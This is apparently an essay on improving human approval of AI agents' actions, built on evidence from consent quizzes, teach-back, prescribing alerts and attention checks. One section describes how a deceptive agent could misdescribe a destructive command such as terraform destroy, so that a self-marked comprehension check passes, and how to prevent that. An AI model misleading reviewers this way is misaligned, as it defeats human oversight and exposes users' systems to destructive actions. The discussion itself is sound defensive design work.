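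The answers to individual questions are more informative than the pass rates. On the second quiz, the odds that a participant knew about giving a urine sample at each visit were 3.4 times what they had been at enrolment, while the odds of knowing that the drug could cause nausea fell to 0.3 times their earlier level. Participants learned about a procedure they went through repeatedly but forgot a risk that many had perhaps never experienced. Similarly, a reviewer who has watched an agent run a command safely a hundred times will know well what it usually does, but may have forgotten how it can go wrong.

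The quiz kept few people out of the trial, barring 25 while 1,995 joined. About 93% of those who failed the first time passed the second, which is less surprising given that their median first score was 15, one short of a pass. They did worse on later quizzes than people who had passed immediately, so passing on a second attempt didn't mean they had caught up.

The quiz also contained a translation error that the researchers discovered only when they analysed the results. One statement said, correctly, that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, but the Setswana translation said that it would help protect the liver. The original answer key would have given people who took the quiz in Setswana a point for agreeing, and 54% of them did agree at enrolment. A nurse using that key could have talked a volunteer out of a correct belief.

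### Whether a shorter text does as well

A quiz would be unnecessary if a simpler form worked well enough. In the 2013 review, the three trials of simpler forms with real decisions had an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The review's large overall average seems to support simpler forms, but it came mostly from simulated studies, in which people only imagined joining.

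Grady and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They randomly assigned 154 START sites to use either a standard consent form, with a template of 5,927 words, or a concise one of 1,821 words. Volunteers in both groups had a median comprehension score of 13 out of 16. The question about randomisation was answered correctly by 82% of those given the standard form and 80% of those given the concise one. Cutting two-thirds of the words did not affect comprehension, but fewer people complained about the length.

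Sending the consent form early may matter more. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86% of volunteers answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 78% at other sites. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for education and other factors, but the sites chose their own practice, so the difference may be due to how well organised they were. At the start of a task, an agent could similarly list the destructive commands it expects to need, before the reviewer is in a hurry to approve them.

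Writers can change a consent form's wording and layout as well as its length. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms for the same stroke study among 334 American adults, who imagined being asked to join. People answered 66% of questions correctly after reading the original 21-page form, 69% after a three-page summary, and 79% after a 14-page version with plain language, tables of risks and timelines of visits. Only 31% of those who read the original could name the drug's most common risk, compared with 68% of those who read the 14-page version.

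Participants couldn't look back at the form or ask staff about it, so the advantage might shrink in a real study. But the 13-percentage-point gain came without a quiz. Most approval prompts are already much shorter than any consent form and leave out important information. The poor result for the three-page summary is a reason to work on showing the action's consequences clearly before adding a question about them.

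### Whether people decided differently

Most of these researchers measured only knowledge and sometimes enrolment. According to Nishimura and colleagues, efforts to improve consent lowered enrolment in only one of the trials that tracked it. In that trial, from 1986, doctors had to tell cancer patients everything about the study, and patients understood more but fewer of them joined.

Other evidence is mixed on whether better-informed people are more willing to consent. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review in which people who received more information and more time to think tended to consent less often. In the biobank survey by Beskow and colleagues, people with higher scores were more willing to take part. *Broad consent for health care–embedded biobanking* (2017) reports the same pattern among hospital patients, but also that wanting to help others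 influenced their decisions more than factual knowledge did. Tănase and colleagues found no relationship between scores and willingness to sign. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, 19% of those who read the clearest form said they would probably join, compared with 29% of those who read the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

Total enrolment is a poor measure of how an explanation affects people's decisions. If a better explanation persuades ten people to join and deters ten others, the total stays the same although 20 people have changed their minds. Neither a higher nor a lower total is better in itself, because whether joining is the right choice depends on the person.

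Research on patient decision aids gets around this problem by checking whether patients' choices match their values. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the options for a treatment or screening test and helps patients work out which outcomes matter most to them. The Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues combines randomised trials of these aids and concludes that they improve knowledge and probably also lead to more choices that are both informed and consistent with patients' values. Since a choice has to be informed to count, some of the second benefit may only reflect the improvement in knowledge.

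Decision aids connect the facts to what the patient is trying to achieve, without requiring the patient to pass a test. A question about what a command does fails to make that connection. The reviewer who understood exactly which branches an agent would delete, but not whether the user wanted them deleted from the server, needed help making it. A prompt modelled on a decision aid might read, "Did you mean the copies on your computer, or everyone's?"

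### From one consent to hundreds of approvals

A volunteer usually decides once, with plenty of time. The consent meetings that Atal and colleagues observed lasted 32 minutes on average, and almost half the START sites usually spent an hour or more explaining the study. A developer facing a hundred approval prompts a day has far less time for each. Volunteers also have a strong reason to concentrate, because the study will affect their own bodies, while reviewers protecting someone else's system may try less hard. Even with these advantages, about one in five START volunteers enrolled without understanding that their treatment would be assigned at random.

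Consent research also provides almost no evidence about habituation. In Botswana, hardly anyone took the quiz more than five times in three years. Even decades of success with consent tests like this would not show whether people get bored with a check that appears several times an hour.

Questions are also harder to write for agent approvals. A research team can spend months on one quiz and give it to thousands of people, and the Botswana team still wrote a statement that meant the opposite of what they intended. Software that checks whether people understand an agent's actions would have to write a new question for each action within seconds and use it untested.

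Organisations would also have to decide what happens to people who fail. In *Exploring understanding of "understanding"*, Beskow and Weinfurt put this question to the experts who had chosen the content of the biobank quiz. The experts had agreed on what people must understand for their consent to be valid, but were then shown how many Americans still got each question wrong on the second try. "We all kinda backed down," one said. For several of the facts the panel had called essential, more than 30% of the experts now said that people who didn't understand them should be allowed to join anyway.

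Many of the experts justified a low threshold by pointing out that biobanks carry little risk and have other safeguards. That argument is reasonable for a biobank but much weaker for a command that deletes a production database. A company whose check stops a third of its developers would still face the same pressure to lower the standard.

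## Trials of teach-back in clinical communication

In teach-back, patients restate what they were told, and the clinician explains again anything they get wrong. Unlike a consent test, it has no failing result that staff must decide how to handle. Patients seem to remember more afterwards, at least for a few days, and parents measure medicine more accurately after a larger intervention that includes teach-back. There is much less evidence about the effect of teach-back alone.

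### A conversation about an antibiotic

*Teach-back*, a training module from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), compares two versions of a conversation in which a clinician prescribes amoxicillin for a girl's ear infection, to be taken at breakfast, lunch and dinner for 10 days. In the first, the clinician asks whether the girl's mother has any questions, and the mother says no. In the second, the clinician says she wants to make sure she is being clear and asks the mother to explain in her own words what she needs to do at home. The mother correctly answers that her daughter needs the antibiotic at every meal for 10 days, but adds that the girl is at school during the day and the school doesn't like to give medicines. The clinician then changes the prescription to two doses a day, at breakfast and dinner.

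The mother understood the instructions and would have passed a quiz on them, but Anna might still have missed her lunchtime doses. Having to describe what she would do at home led the mother to mention an obstacle the clinician didn't know about.

When a patient gets something wrong, the clinician takes the blame. A script from Alliant Health (2023) begins, "I must not have explained that very well." The clinician then explains again what the medicine is for and how to take it, and asks the patient to repeat the explanation. AHRQ advises clinicians to try a different approach each time until the patient can describe the information correctly. It also warns that patients who parrot the clinician's words may not have understood them. Clinicians shouldn't ask "Do you understand?", because patients tend to say yes whether or not they understand.

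Teach-back aims only at the earlier model's teaching effect. It has no screening effect, because the patient goes home with the medicine however well they answer. Any benefit must come from patients understanding more or from clinicians improving the plan.

### What patients remember

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) studied 483 adults leaving a Dutch emergency department with a new medical problem. The first 239 had an ordinary discharge conversation with a doctor. A nurse used teach-back with the next 244 after the doctor spoke with them. A researcher then asked each patient about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring them back, and asked again by phone two to four days later.

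| Patients who didn't fully understand at least one topic | Ordinary discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| Two to four days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |

The nurse had just gone over the same four topics, so the first result mostly shows that people can repeat what they said a few minutes earlier. The second result is more useful because it was measured a few days later, when teach-back's advantage had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 19. The researchers studied one group after the other instead of assigning patients at random, so other differences may have contributed. For example, 68% of the first group left during the department's busiest hours, compared with 44% of the second. The researchers adjusted for this and found no significant effect on the scores.

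Reviews disagree about whether teach-back reliably improves knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, only five of them randomised trials, and found that knowledge was one of the most consistently improved outcomes. A 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, as described in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026), included only randomised trials and found no consistent effect on knowledge. It found improvements in patients' confidence and in how well they followed health advice, but the certainty of that evidence was low or very low. The different study designs may explain the disagreement, since a hospital that introduces teach-back often improves other things at the same time.

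People can also keep up a behaviour after forgetting the facts behind it. In a study that Rosa and colleagues reviewed, patients learned to check their own pulse for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Immediately afterwards, 93% could name at least one symptom. Three weeks later only 44.7% could, but 94.7% were still checking their pulse every day. This is good for patients, because the pulse check can work without the facts, but it would be bad if reviewers kept explaining commands long after they had forgotten which dangers to look for.

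The evidence from surgery, where teach-back is also called repeat-back, is thinner. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, found only a few preliminary trials, with positive results. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* adds a simulation with 34 patients. Its researchers found the results encouraging but note that real patients, unlike the people in the simulation, may be anxious or in pain before an operation.

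### Whether parents give the right dose

The best evidence that teach-back can change behaviour comes from studies of parents giving children liquid medicine, because researchers can measure the dose. Şenol et al. reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 parents and other caregivers. Three of the trials (Yin et al., Li et al. and Carroll et al.) were about medicines.

| Trial | Mistake | With teach-back | Usual care |
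|---|---|---|---|
| Yin (2008), daily medicine | Dose wrong by more than 20% | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Yin (2008), medicine taken as needed | Dose wrong by more than 20% | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Li (2020) | Couldn't identify a safe dose | 29% | 55% |
| Carroll (2024) | Any error in the dose at home | 30.4% | 54.2% |

Carroll and colleagues studied 198 caregivers whose children were leaving hospital with a new liquid medicine, and randomly assigned half of them to standard counselling. The other half received instructions with pictures, a demonstration of the dose and teach-back, and then had to measure the dose themselves. About two days later, researchers observed 151 of the caregivers measuring a dose at home. The teach-back group made fewer errors, but most errors in both groups were probably small, since doses were wrong by an average of 1.0% with teach-back and 3.3% without.

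The trial also shows that people can know the correct dose and still measure it wrongly. In the teach-back group, 93% of caregivers reported the correct dose, but 30% made an error when measuring it. Even if everyone who reported the wrong dose also measured it wrongly, roughly one caregiver in five knew the dose but mismeasured it. For this reason, AHRQ recommends asking patients to demonstrate a dose. The closest equivalent in an approval prompt is a prediction question.

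Li and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks because they reached only 35 of the 66 caregivers in the teach-back group, compared with 62 of 83 in the other group. If none of the caregivers they couldn't reach knew a safe dose, then 38% of the teach-back group and 34% of the other group knew one, and the advantage would almost disappear.

All three trials combined teach-back with other help, such as plain language, pictures or a dosing syringe, so they can't show how much teach-back contributed. A 2018 trial by Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating its effect. All 85 caregivers received counselling, with a visual aid, on how much fluoride toothpaste to use on a young child's brush, and about half also did teach-back. The teach-back group got slightly nearer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.40).

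In another trial, with 60 children with diabetes and their mothers, teach-back did no better than multimedia lessons, though both did much better than routine education. Blood sugar fell so far in both groups that Şenol and colleagues question whether short lessons could have caused the drop.

Chen's trial gives no reason to think that restating adds much once people have seen a clear picture, though it was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

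### Readmissions and satisfaction

Hospitals hope that patients who understand their instructions will be less likely to be readmitted. Rosa and colleagues describe two programmes that included teach-back. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2% in a programme for heart-failure patients, and from 25.8% to 12.0% in one for patients who had had bypass surgery. Both programmes also changed other parts of patients' care, so teach-back may have contributed little to these reductions.

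Studies that looked at teach-back more directly were less encouraging. White and colleagues (2013) followed 276 patients with heart failure and found no significant link between answering the teach-back questions correctly and staying out of hospital. In a randomised trial by Oh and colleagues, patients who received teach-back looked after themselves better a week later, but their unplanned healthcare use over the first month didn't differ significantly from other patients'. Seely and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found 45% lower odds of readmission, which means a smaller percentage fall in the readmission rate. That meta-analysis combined only three studies and had a high risk of selection bias.

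The results for satisfaction conflict. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* reports that seven studies of teach-back found better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction, and patients in one of them found it "condescending". Shichijo and Ko (2023), in *Patient Safety in Transitions of Care*, describe a nurse-led programme in which 97% of patients were satisfied with what they learned about their medicines, compared with 46.9% of those who had usual care. That programme included more than teach-back, including lessons built around what patients most needed to know. Tone may also matter. A senior developer who has to explain a routine command before approving it could easily find the request condescending.

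### How often clinicians skip it

Teach-back takes little time. In the Dutch study it added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge conversation of just over three minutes, though the longest took nearly nine minutes. Clinicians still rarely use it. Shichijo and Ko describe a study in which Trivedi and colleagues spent 155 hours observing 33 patients on the day they left hospital and saw only one receive teach-back.

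Clinicians overestimate how often they use teach-back. In a 2019 study by Seely and colleagues, medical residents thought they used it with 60% of patients, but the true figure was 2.5%. After training, it rose to 53%.

Lack of time is probably only part of the reason some clinicians don't use teach-back. *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice*, based on interviews and observations of hospital staff, found that teach-back could feel unnatural and make staff insecure, and that these feelings affected whether they kept using it. One doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* worried that saying "Tell me what I just told you" would sound condescending.

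Awkwardness wouldn't stop software from prompting for a restatement every time. But always prompting would remove the flexibility clinicians have to skip the step when it would be pointless. Reviewers would get tired of the prompts, and unlike patients, they can often switch them off.

### Why reading something back isn't enough

Pilots and laboratory staff use a similar method called read-back. A pilot repeats the altitude given by an air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes. When a laboratory phones a ward with an urgent test result, the nurse reads the number back for the same reason. Read-back confirms that the message was heard correctly, so the controller wants exact repetition, whereas in teach-back exact repetition may mean that the patient hasn't understood.

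One of the experts in *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* describes a misunderstanding that read-back would have missed. A doctor asked a patient taking glipizide for diabetes to add metformin twice a day. The patient thought metformin was a replacement and stopped taking glipizide, and neither of them discovered the mistake for three months. The patient could have read back "metformin, twice a day" perfectly, but asking "Which medicines will you take each day?" would probably have exposed the mistake.

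Read-back also depends on the speaker noticing a wrong repetition. If, for illustration, pilots misheard one instruction in 100 and controllers missed one wrong read-back in five, one instruction in 500 would go wrong unnoticed. Read-back reduces errors this way only because the controller knows the right altitude. If the controller gives the wrong altitude, the pilot can repeat it correctly and neither will notice the error.

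### When the agent both explains and marks

When a reviewer restates an action, the software can correct misunderstandings, as a clinician can when a patient restates instructions. But an agent that both explains its action and marks the restatement can miss its own mistake, like the controller who gave the wrong altitude. If it describes `terraform destroy` as a way to remove duplicates and the reviewer repeats this, the agent will mark the answer correct. A deceptive agent could exploit this, and an honest agent that has misread the situation would cause the same problem.

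An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. In the Dutch study, doctors told only 63% of patients which symptoms should bring them back to hospital. The researchers asked patients only about topics the doctor had covered. In the teach-back group, 13 patients didn't fully understand the warning about symptoms, but another 83 hadn't heard it from the doctor at all. (Some of the 83 had fractures and may have heard it from the nurse who applied the cast.) Teach-back helped patients understand what the doctor said, but it couldn't supply what the doctor left out. Similarly, if an agent leaves the backups out of its explanation, a restatement that also leaves them out will look complete.

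The marker therefore needs a source of truth that the agent didn't write. The simplest is the command itself, which is enough to correct a reviewer who thinks that `rm -rf dist/` deletes the whole project. For a command like `npm test`, the marker also needs the script it runs and a record of recent changes, which the agent must not be able to edit.

A dry run, which previews what a command would do without doing it, is better still when available. `terraform plan -destroy` lists the resources that Terraform would delete. On the night Grigorev lost his database, the list would have included his live systems, and an answer that mentioned only duplicates would have conflicted with it. The preview has to go straight from Terraform to the marker, because a summary written by the agent would bring back the original problem. The action that runs must also match the preview, and Terraform can ensure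 this by saving a plan and later carrying out exactly that plan. However, many commands have no preview, and a malicious script could behave differently during a test.

An AI model could compare the reviewer's answer with the preview. This model shouldn't see the agent's explanation, for the same reason that Anthropic keeps the agent's descriptions away from its automated check. A second copy of the agent's own model might also misread the preview in the same way the agent did. Sankaranarayanan's programming experiment, which similarly had people explain and try again, used another company's model to mark the explanations. That reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

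None of these sources can establish what the user wanted. In the example of the old branches, a reviewer might say that the command will delete the branches from their laptop, while the preview shows that it will delete them from the server. Software that treats every mismatch as the reviewer's mistake would explain the server deletion again until the reviewer could restate it, and then let the command run. But the reviewer may have described exactly what they asked for. The software should therefore be ready to have the agent propose a different command, just as the clinician in the antibiotic example changed the prescription when she learned about the school.

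## Trials of written reasons and forced stops in clinical decisions

Doctors approve orders, many of them routine, on a screen all day, often with several patients on their minds. This is more like reviewing an agent's actions than learning how to take a medicine is. Researchers can also count what doctors order, so these trials measure decisions directly. In the most relevant trial, doctors who had to type a reason wrote fewer unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions, but most of their advantage disappeared in the year after researchers stopped asking for one.

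### A typed reason for each antibiotic

Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, such as colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways to change this over 18 months. They recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and taught all of them the prescribing guidelines. They then randomly assigned each practice to one or more of the interventions, or to none. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, describe how the three worked in a pilot:

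- **Accountable justification:** when a clinician tried to prescribe an antibiotic, an alert summarised the guideline and asked for a typed reason, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the prescription made the request go away.
- **Suggested alternatives:** an alert offered other treatments for the patient's symptoms.
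- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

The main trial counted how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't call for them:

| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
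| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |

The typed reason had the largest estimated effect, but the three estimates are too close and too uncertain to rank. Prescribing in the control group also fell, by 11 points, perhaps because the clinicians knew that researchers were watching. A clinic that introduced the typed reason and compared prescribing before and after would have credited it with a drop of 18 points instead of 7. A company that adds a comprehension check could overestimate its effect in the same way if it only compares incident rates before and after.

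The trial's published plan, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that the trial was aimed at well-informed clinicians who prescribed antibiotics anyway, whereas earlier efforts had mostly assumed that clinicians didn't know the guidelines. The typed reason therefore wasn't a comprehension check. In the earlier model, a comprehension check is meant to raise *r* (understanding), while the typed reason is meant to raise *d* (rejecting a harmful action once it is understood). It may therefore suit a reviewer who knows what a command does but approves it because refusing is a nuisance.

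The trial also counted only visits where an antibiotic was the wrong choice, so anything that made prescribing more tedious would have improved the results. With agent approvals, the same tedium would mostly lead reviewers to block actions they should have approved.

### What happened after the prompts stopped

Linder and colleagues (2017) tracked the same practices for a year after the interventions ended. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the accountable justification group, while it continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 8 points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant. The starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial because the follow-up estimated them separately.

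The effect of peer comparison faded less. Prescribing in that group rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and was still significantly below the control group's. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have noticed quickly when the on-screen prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

Typing reasons for up to 18 months therefore doesn't seem to have created a lasting habit. The effect did last while the prompts were in place, which most of the evidence on comprehension checks doesn't show. But the clinicians rarely saw the prompts. The trial recorded 16,959 relevant visits during the 18 months, and the prompt appeared only if the clinician tried to prescribe. Those visits averaged about 68 per clinician, or less than one a week, while a developer can get through 68 approval prompts in a day.

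### Attempts to repeat the result

The pilot had found no benefit from the typed reason. Its 28 clinicians all worked at one clinic in Chicago, and inappropriate prescribing there fell from 24.7% to 5.2% whichever interventions they received. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left, the pilot could easily have missed a real effect. Clinicians in different groups could also talk to each other, and all of them knew they were in a study. Clinicians could have avoided the prompt by recording a diagnosis that justifies antibiotics, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

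A larger trial by an overlapping team, *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024), was more successful. It included 371 clinicians at 60 practices. All the practices got brief training, and half also got on-screen alerts about three kinds of unnecessary care. One alert, for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men over 75, stated that no guideline recommends the test and described the possible harms. It then warned that if the doctor went ahead without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record," as quoted in HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests*.

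| | Yearly rate per 100 patients at the start | Extra fall with the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary PSA tests | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| Urine tests without a specific reason | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| Overtreatment of diabetes | 16.8 | 1.4 |

These alerts combined a warning about harm, a statement of professional norms and a threat to the doctor's reputation, so the trial can't show how much the justification contributed. The alerts may also have caused harm. Among patients whose diabetes had previously been overtreated, dangerously high blood sugar became slightly more common, by about one extra case per 200 patients. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports on another trial of on-screen nudges to reduce diabetes treatment in older adults. That trial found no effect, although its pilot had shown a modest improvement.

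HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) covers the year after the 2024 trial's alerts ended. PSA testing rose again and the small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared, but urine testing stayed lower. The researchers recommend leaving such alerts in place, or showing them less often so that doctors don't tire of them.

*Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* reviewed 54 randomised trials of nudges in electronic records and found that they were associated with more complete and accurate notes, but the evidence on patients' health was less consistent. An organisation that judges a typed-reason prompt by the reasons its reviewers record could therefore see a great improvement even if they approve the same actions as before.

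### Thinking, writing and having a reader

Typing a reason made clinicians pause to think, took some effort and exposed their decision to colleagues. Other trials give some clues about which of these effects mattered.

Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert may do very little by itself. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied 1,963 hospital clinicians in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alerts warned about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a painkiller of the same family as ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding. One group saw an ordinary alert and the other saw one that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the ordinary alerts and 25% of the ones requiring a response, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

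Peer comparison reduced antibiotic prescribing without interrupting clinicians or asking them to explain their decisions. This suggests that much of the typed reason's effect came from clinicians' concern for their reputation or their own standards. A fairly simple trial could test this by showing every clinician the same text box but telling only half of them that colleagues will be able to read what they write.

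Psychologists have studied the same question in people who work with automated systems. For *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka first had eighty students monitor gauges and a map in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who relied on it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't. A reviewer who trusts an agent's description over the command printed beneath it makes much the same mistake.

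Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

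Professionals may be harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more, but this may be because they were more careful people. The antibiotic trial did change professionals' decisions, but their reasons went into their own patients' records, which probably matter more to a doctor than a simulator session does to a pilot.

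The effect of accountability also depends on timing and audience. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to a well-informed audience that is interested in accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who learn this only afterwards tend to defend their decision, and people who know what the audience wants tend to provide it.

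A text box that appears after the reviewer clicks "approve" therefore comes too late, at least the first few times, before reviewers expect it. Telling them at the start of the session that they will have to give reasons for certain approvals would be better. The audience for those reasons is a harder problem. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians knew that their colleagues knew the guideline, so even a clinician who only wanted to please them would prescribe fewer antibiotics. But a developer who thinks the team mainly wants the work finished could please them by approving everything and writing reassuring reasons.

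### A stop that doctors could barely override

An explanation gate goes further than a typed reason because it can block the action. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in which Strom's team tested a simpler block that didn't depend on any explanation. The trial covered 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely.

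Half the clinicians saw a window blocking the order when they tried to order one drug for a patient already taking the other. The window displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, in which case the clinician should phone the pharmacy. Clinicians could also get the order through by entering prevention of a particular kind of pneumonia as the reason, though the window didn't mention this. Pharmacists phoned the other half to warn them about the combination, as they had before the trial.

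Clinicians who encountered the block abandoned the order 57% of the time (111 of 194 alerts), compared with 13.5% in the other group (20 of 148 cases). The alert that only required a response had made no difference to painkiller orders. The two trials used different drugs and comparison groups, but a contrast this large suggests that the block caused most of the reduction in orders.

In both figures, "gave up" meant only that the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, so someone who reordered it an hour later counted as a success. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 repeat orders in the blocked group were for warfarin. The window had told clinicians who wanted warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, so some of the repeat orders counted as failures may have come from clinicians who were following its instructions.

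The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early, after about six months, because the block had delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board judged the risk serious enough to end the trial. The board had originally worried that it might be unethical to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert.

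The block delayed necessary treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders set it off, or about one in 13. It led clinicians to give up about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate, or roughly 21 for each delay. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because nobody had counted how many cases of bleeding the block prevented.

A shell command can usually wait, so wrongly blocking one usually just delays the developer. But if an agent proposes an urgent action, such as canceling a stolen password or restarting a service that customers depend on, the reviewer may fail the comprehension check while the damage continues. Reviewers need a quick way to bypass the check for such actions, preferably by referring them to a second person who can approve them immediately, and the prompt has to show this option.

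The block's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Only 55 clinicians ever triggered it, between three and four times each on average. That seems too few times for them to have become bored with it, so perhaps they were learning how to get past it.

### What an approval prompt would need

For an approval prompt to reproduce the antibiotic result, someone would first need to read the reasons. Many developers approve an agent's commands alone on their own computers, where writing a reason that nobody will see adds effort without affecting their reputation. On a team, the software could name a colleague who will read the reasons for high-risk approvals. None of these trials tested a named reader, but a specific person seems harder to ignore than the possibility that someone might look. The work of Skitka and colleagues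 suggests that this reader should care more about whether the approvals were right than about how quickly the work got done.

The reason also has to stay on record, and the record should show when none was given. Organisations may resist this. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, a 2022 trial, asked doctors to justify prescribing opioids, but the committees in charge of the record system asked the researchers not to state directly that a doctor had given no justification. Without that statement, a doctor could skip the justification with nothing in the record to alert colleagues.

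Finally, the prompts must be rare. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the plan for a trial of opioid prescribing, limits requests for a reason to three dangerous kinds of order, such as a high dose, for patients whom a statistical model rates as higher risk. An agent's software could similarly require a reason only before the few risky, hard-to-undo actions that justify a comprehension check. If this happened about once a week, as often as the antibiotic clinicians saw a relevant patient, a developer who now answers 100 prompts a day would give a reason for about one action in 500.

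Reviewers should probably have to answer "Why should this happen?", which requires a judgment that "What will this do?" does not. In the case of the old branches, the reviewer might have noticed that nobody had asked to delete the copies on the server if they had needed to tell a colleague why those copies had to be deleted.

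## What attention checks measure in surveys and crowdsourcing

Asking reviewers to justify a command won't help much if they haven't read it. Survey researchers have a similar problem with people who click through questionnaires for money or course credit, and they use attention checks to find them. These checks are fairly good at showing who skipped the instructions. Sending people back to read what they skipped also seems to make them more careful. The checks seem to have little effect on people who pass, except on questions that already look like puzzles.

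### Four kinds of check

The best-known attention check hides an instruction in a paragraph. In *Instructional manipulation checks*, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced a question that seems to ask which sports people play. The paragraph above the list of sports tells them to ignore the list and click the question's title instead. Anyone who picks a sport or clicks "continue" probably hasn't read the paragraph.

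A simpler kind of check states the instruction openly, by including "Select 'strongly agree'" in a set of statements to rate. Pollsters also call this a "directed choice" question, as in Morning Consult's *About Our Survey Research Innovation*. Kung and colleagues (2018) report that such items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents. Other checks give no instruction but have only one sensible answer. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) quotes one that asks people whether they have ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

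Comprehension questions test whether people understood the material they need for the task. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gives an example about two programmes for fighting a disease. Under Program A, 400 people will die. Under Program B, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that 600 will. Respondents must say which programme has the more certain effect, and the correct answer is A.

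Gold questions come from crowdsourcing, where companies pay large numbers of people online to do small tasks such as labelling photographs. The company mixes in a few photographs that experts have already labelled and compares the worker's labels with the experts'. A gold question looks like the rest of the work and contains no hidden instruction, so the worker passes by doing the job correctly.

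### Who fails, and what else they miss

Failure rates depend heavily on the check and the setting. Oppenheimer and colleagues first gave a paper version of the sports question to Stanford students. Among those considering a psychology degree, who had some reason to take the survey seriously, 17.5% failed. Among less motivated students, 28.7% failed when unsupervised and 14.0% when supervised. At New York University, 46% failed in one experiment and 35% in another.

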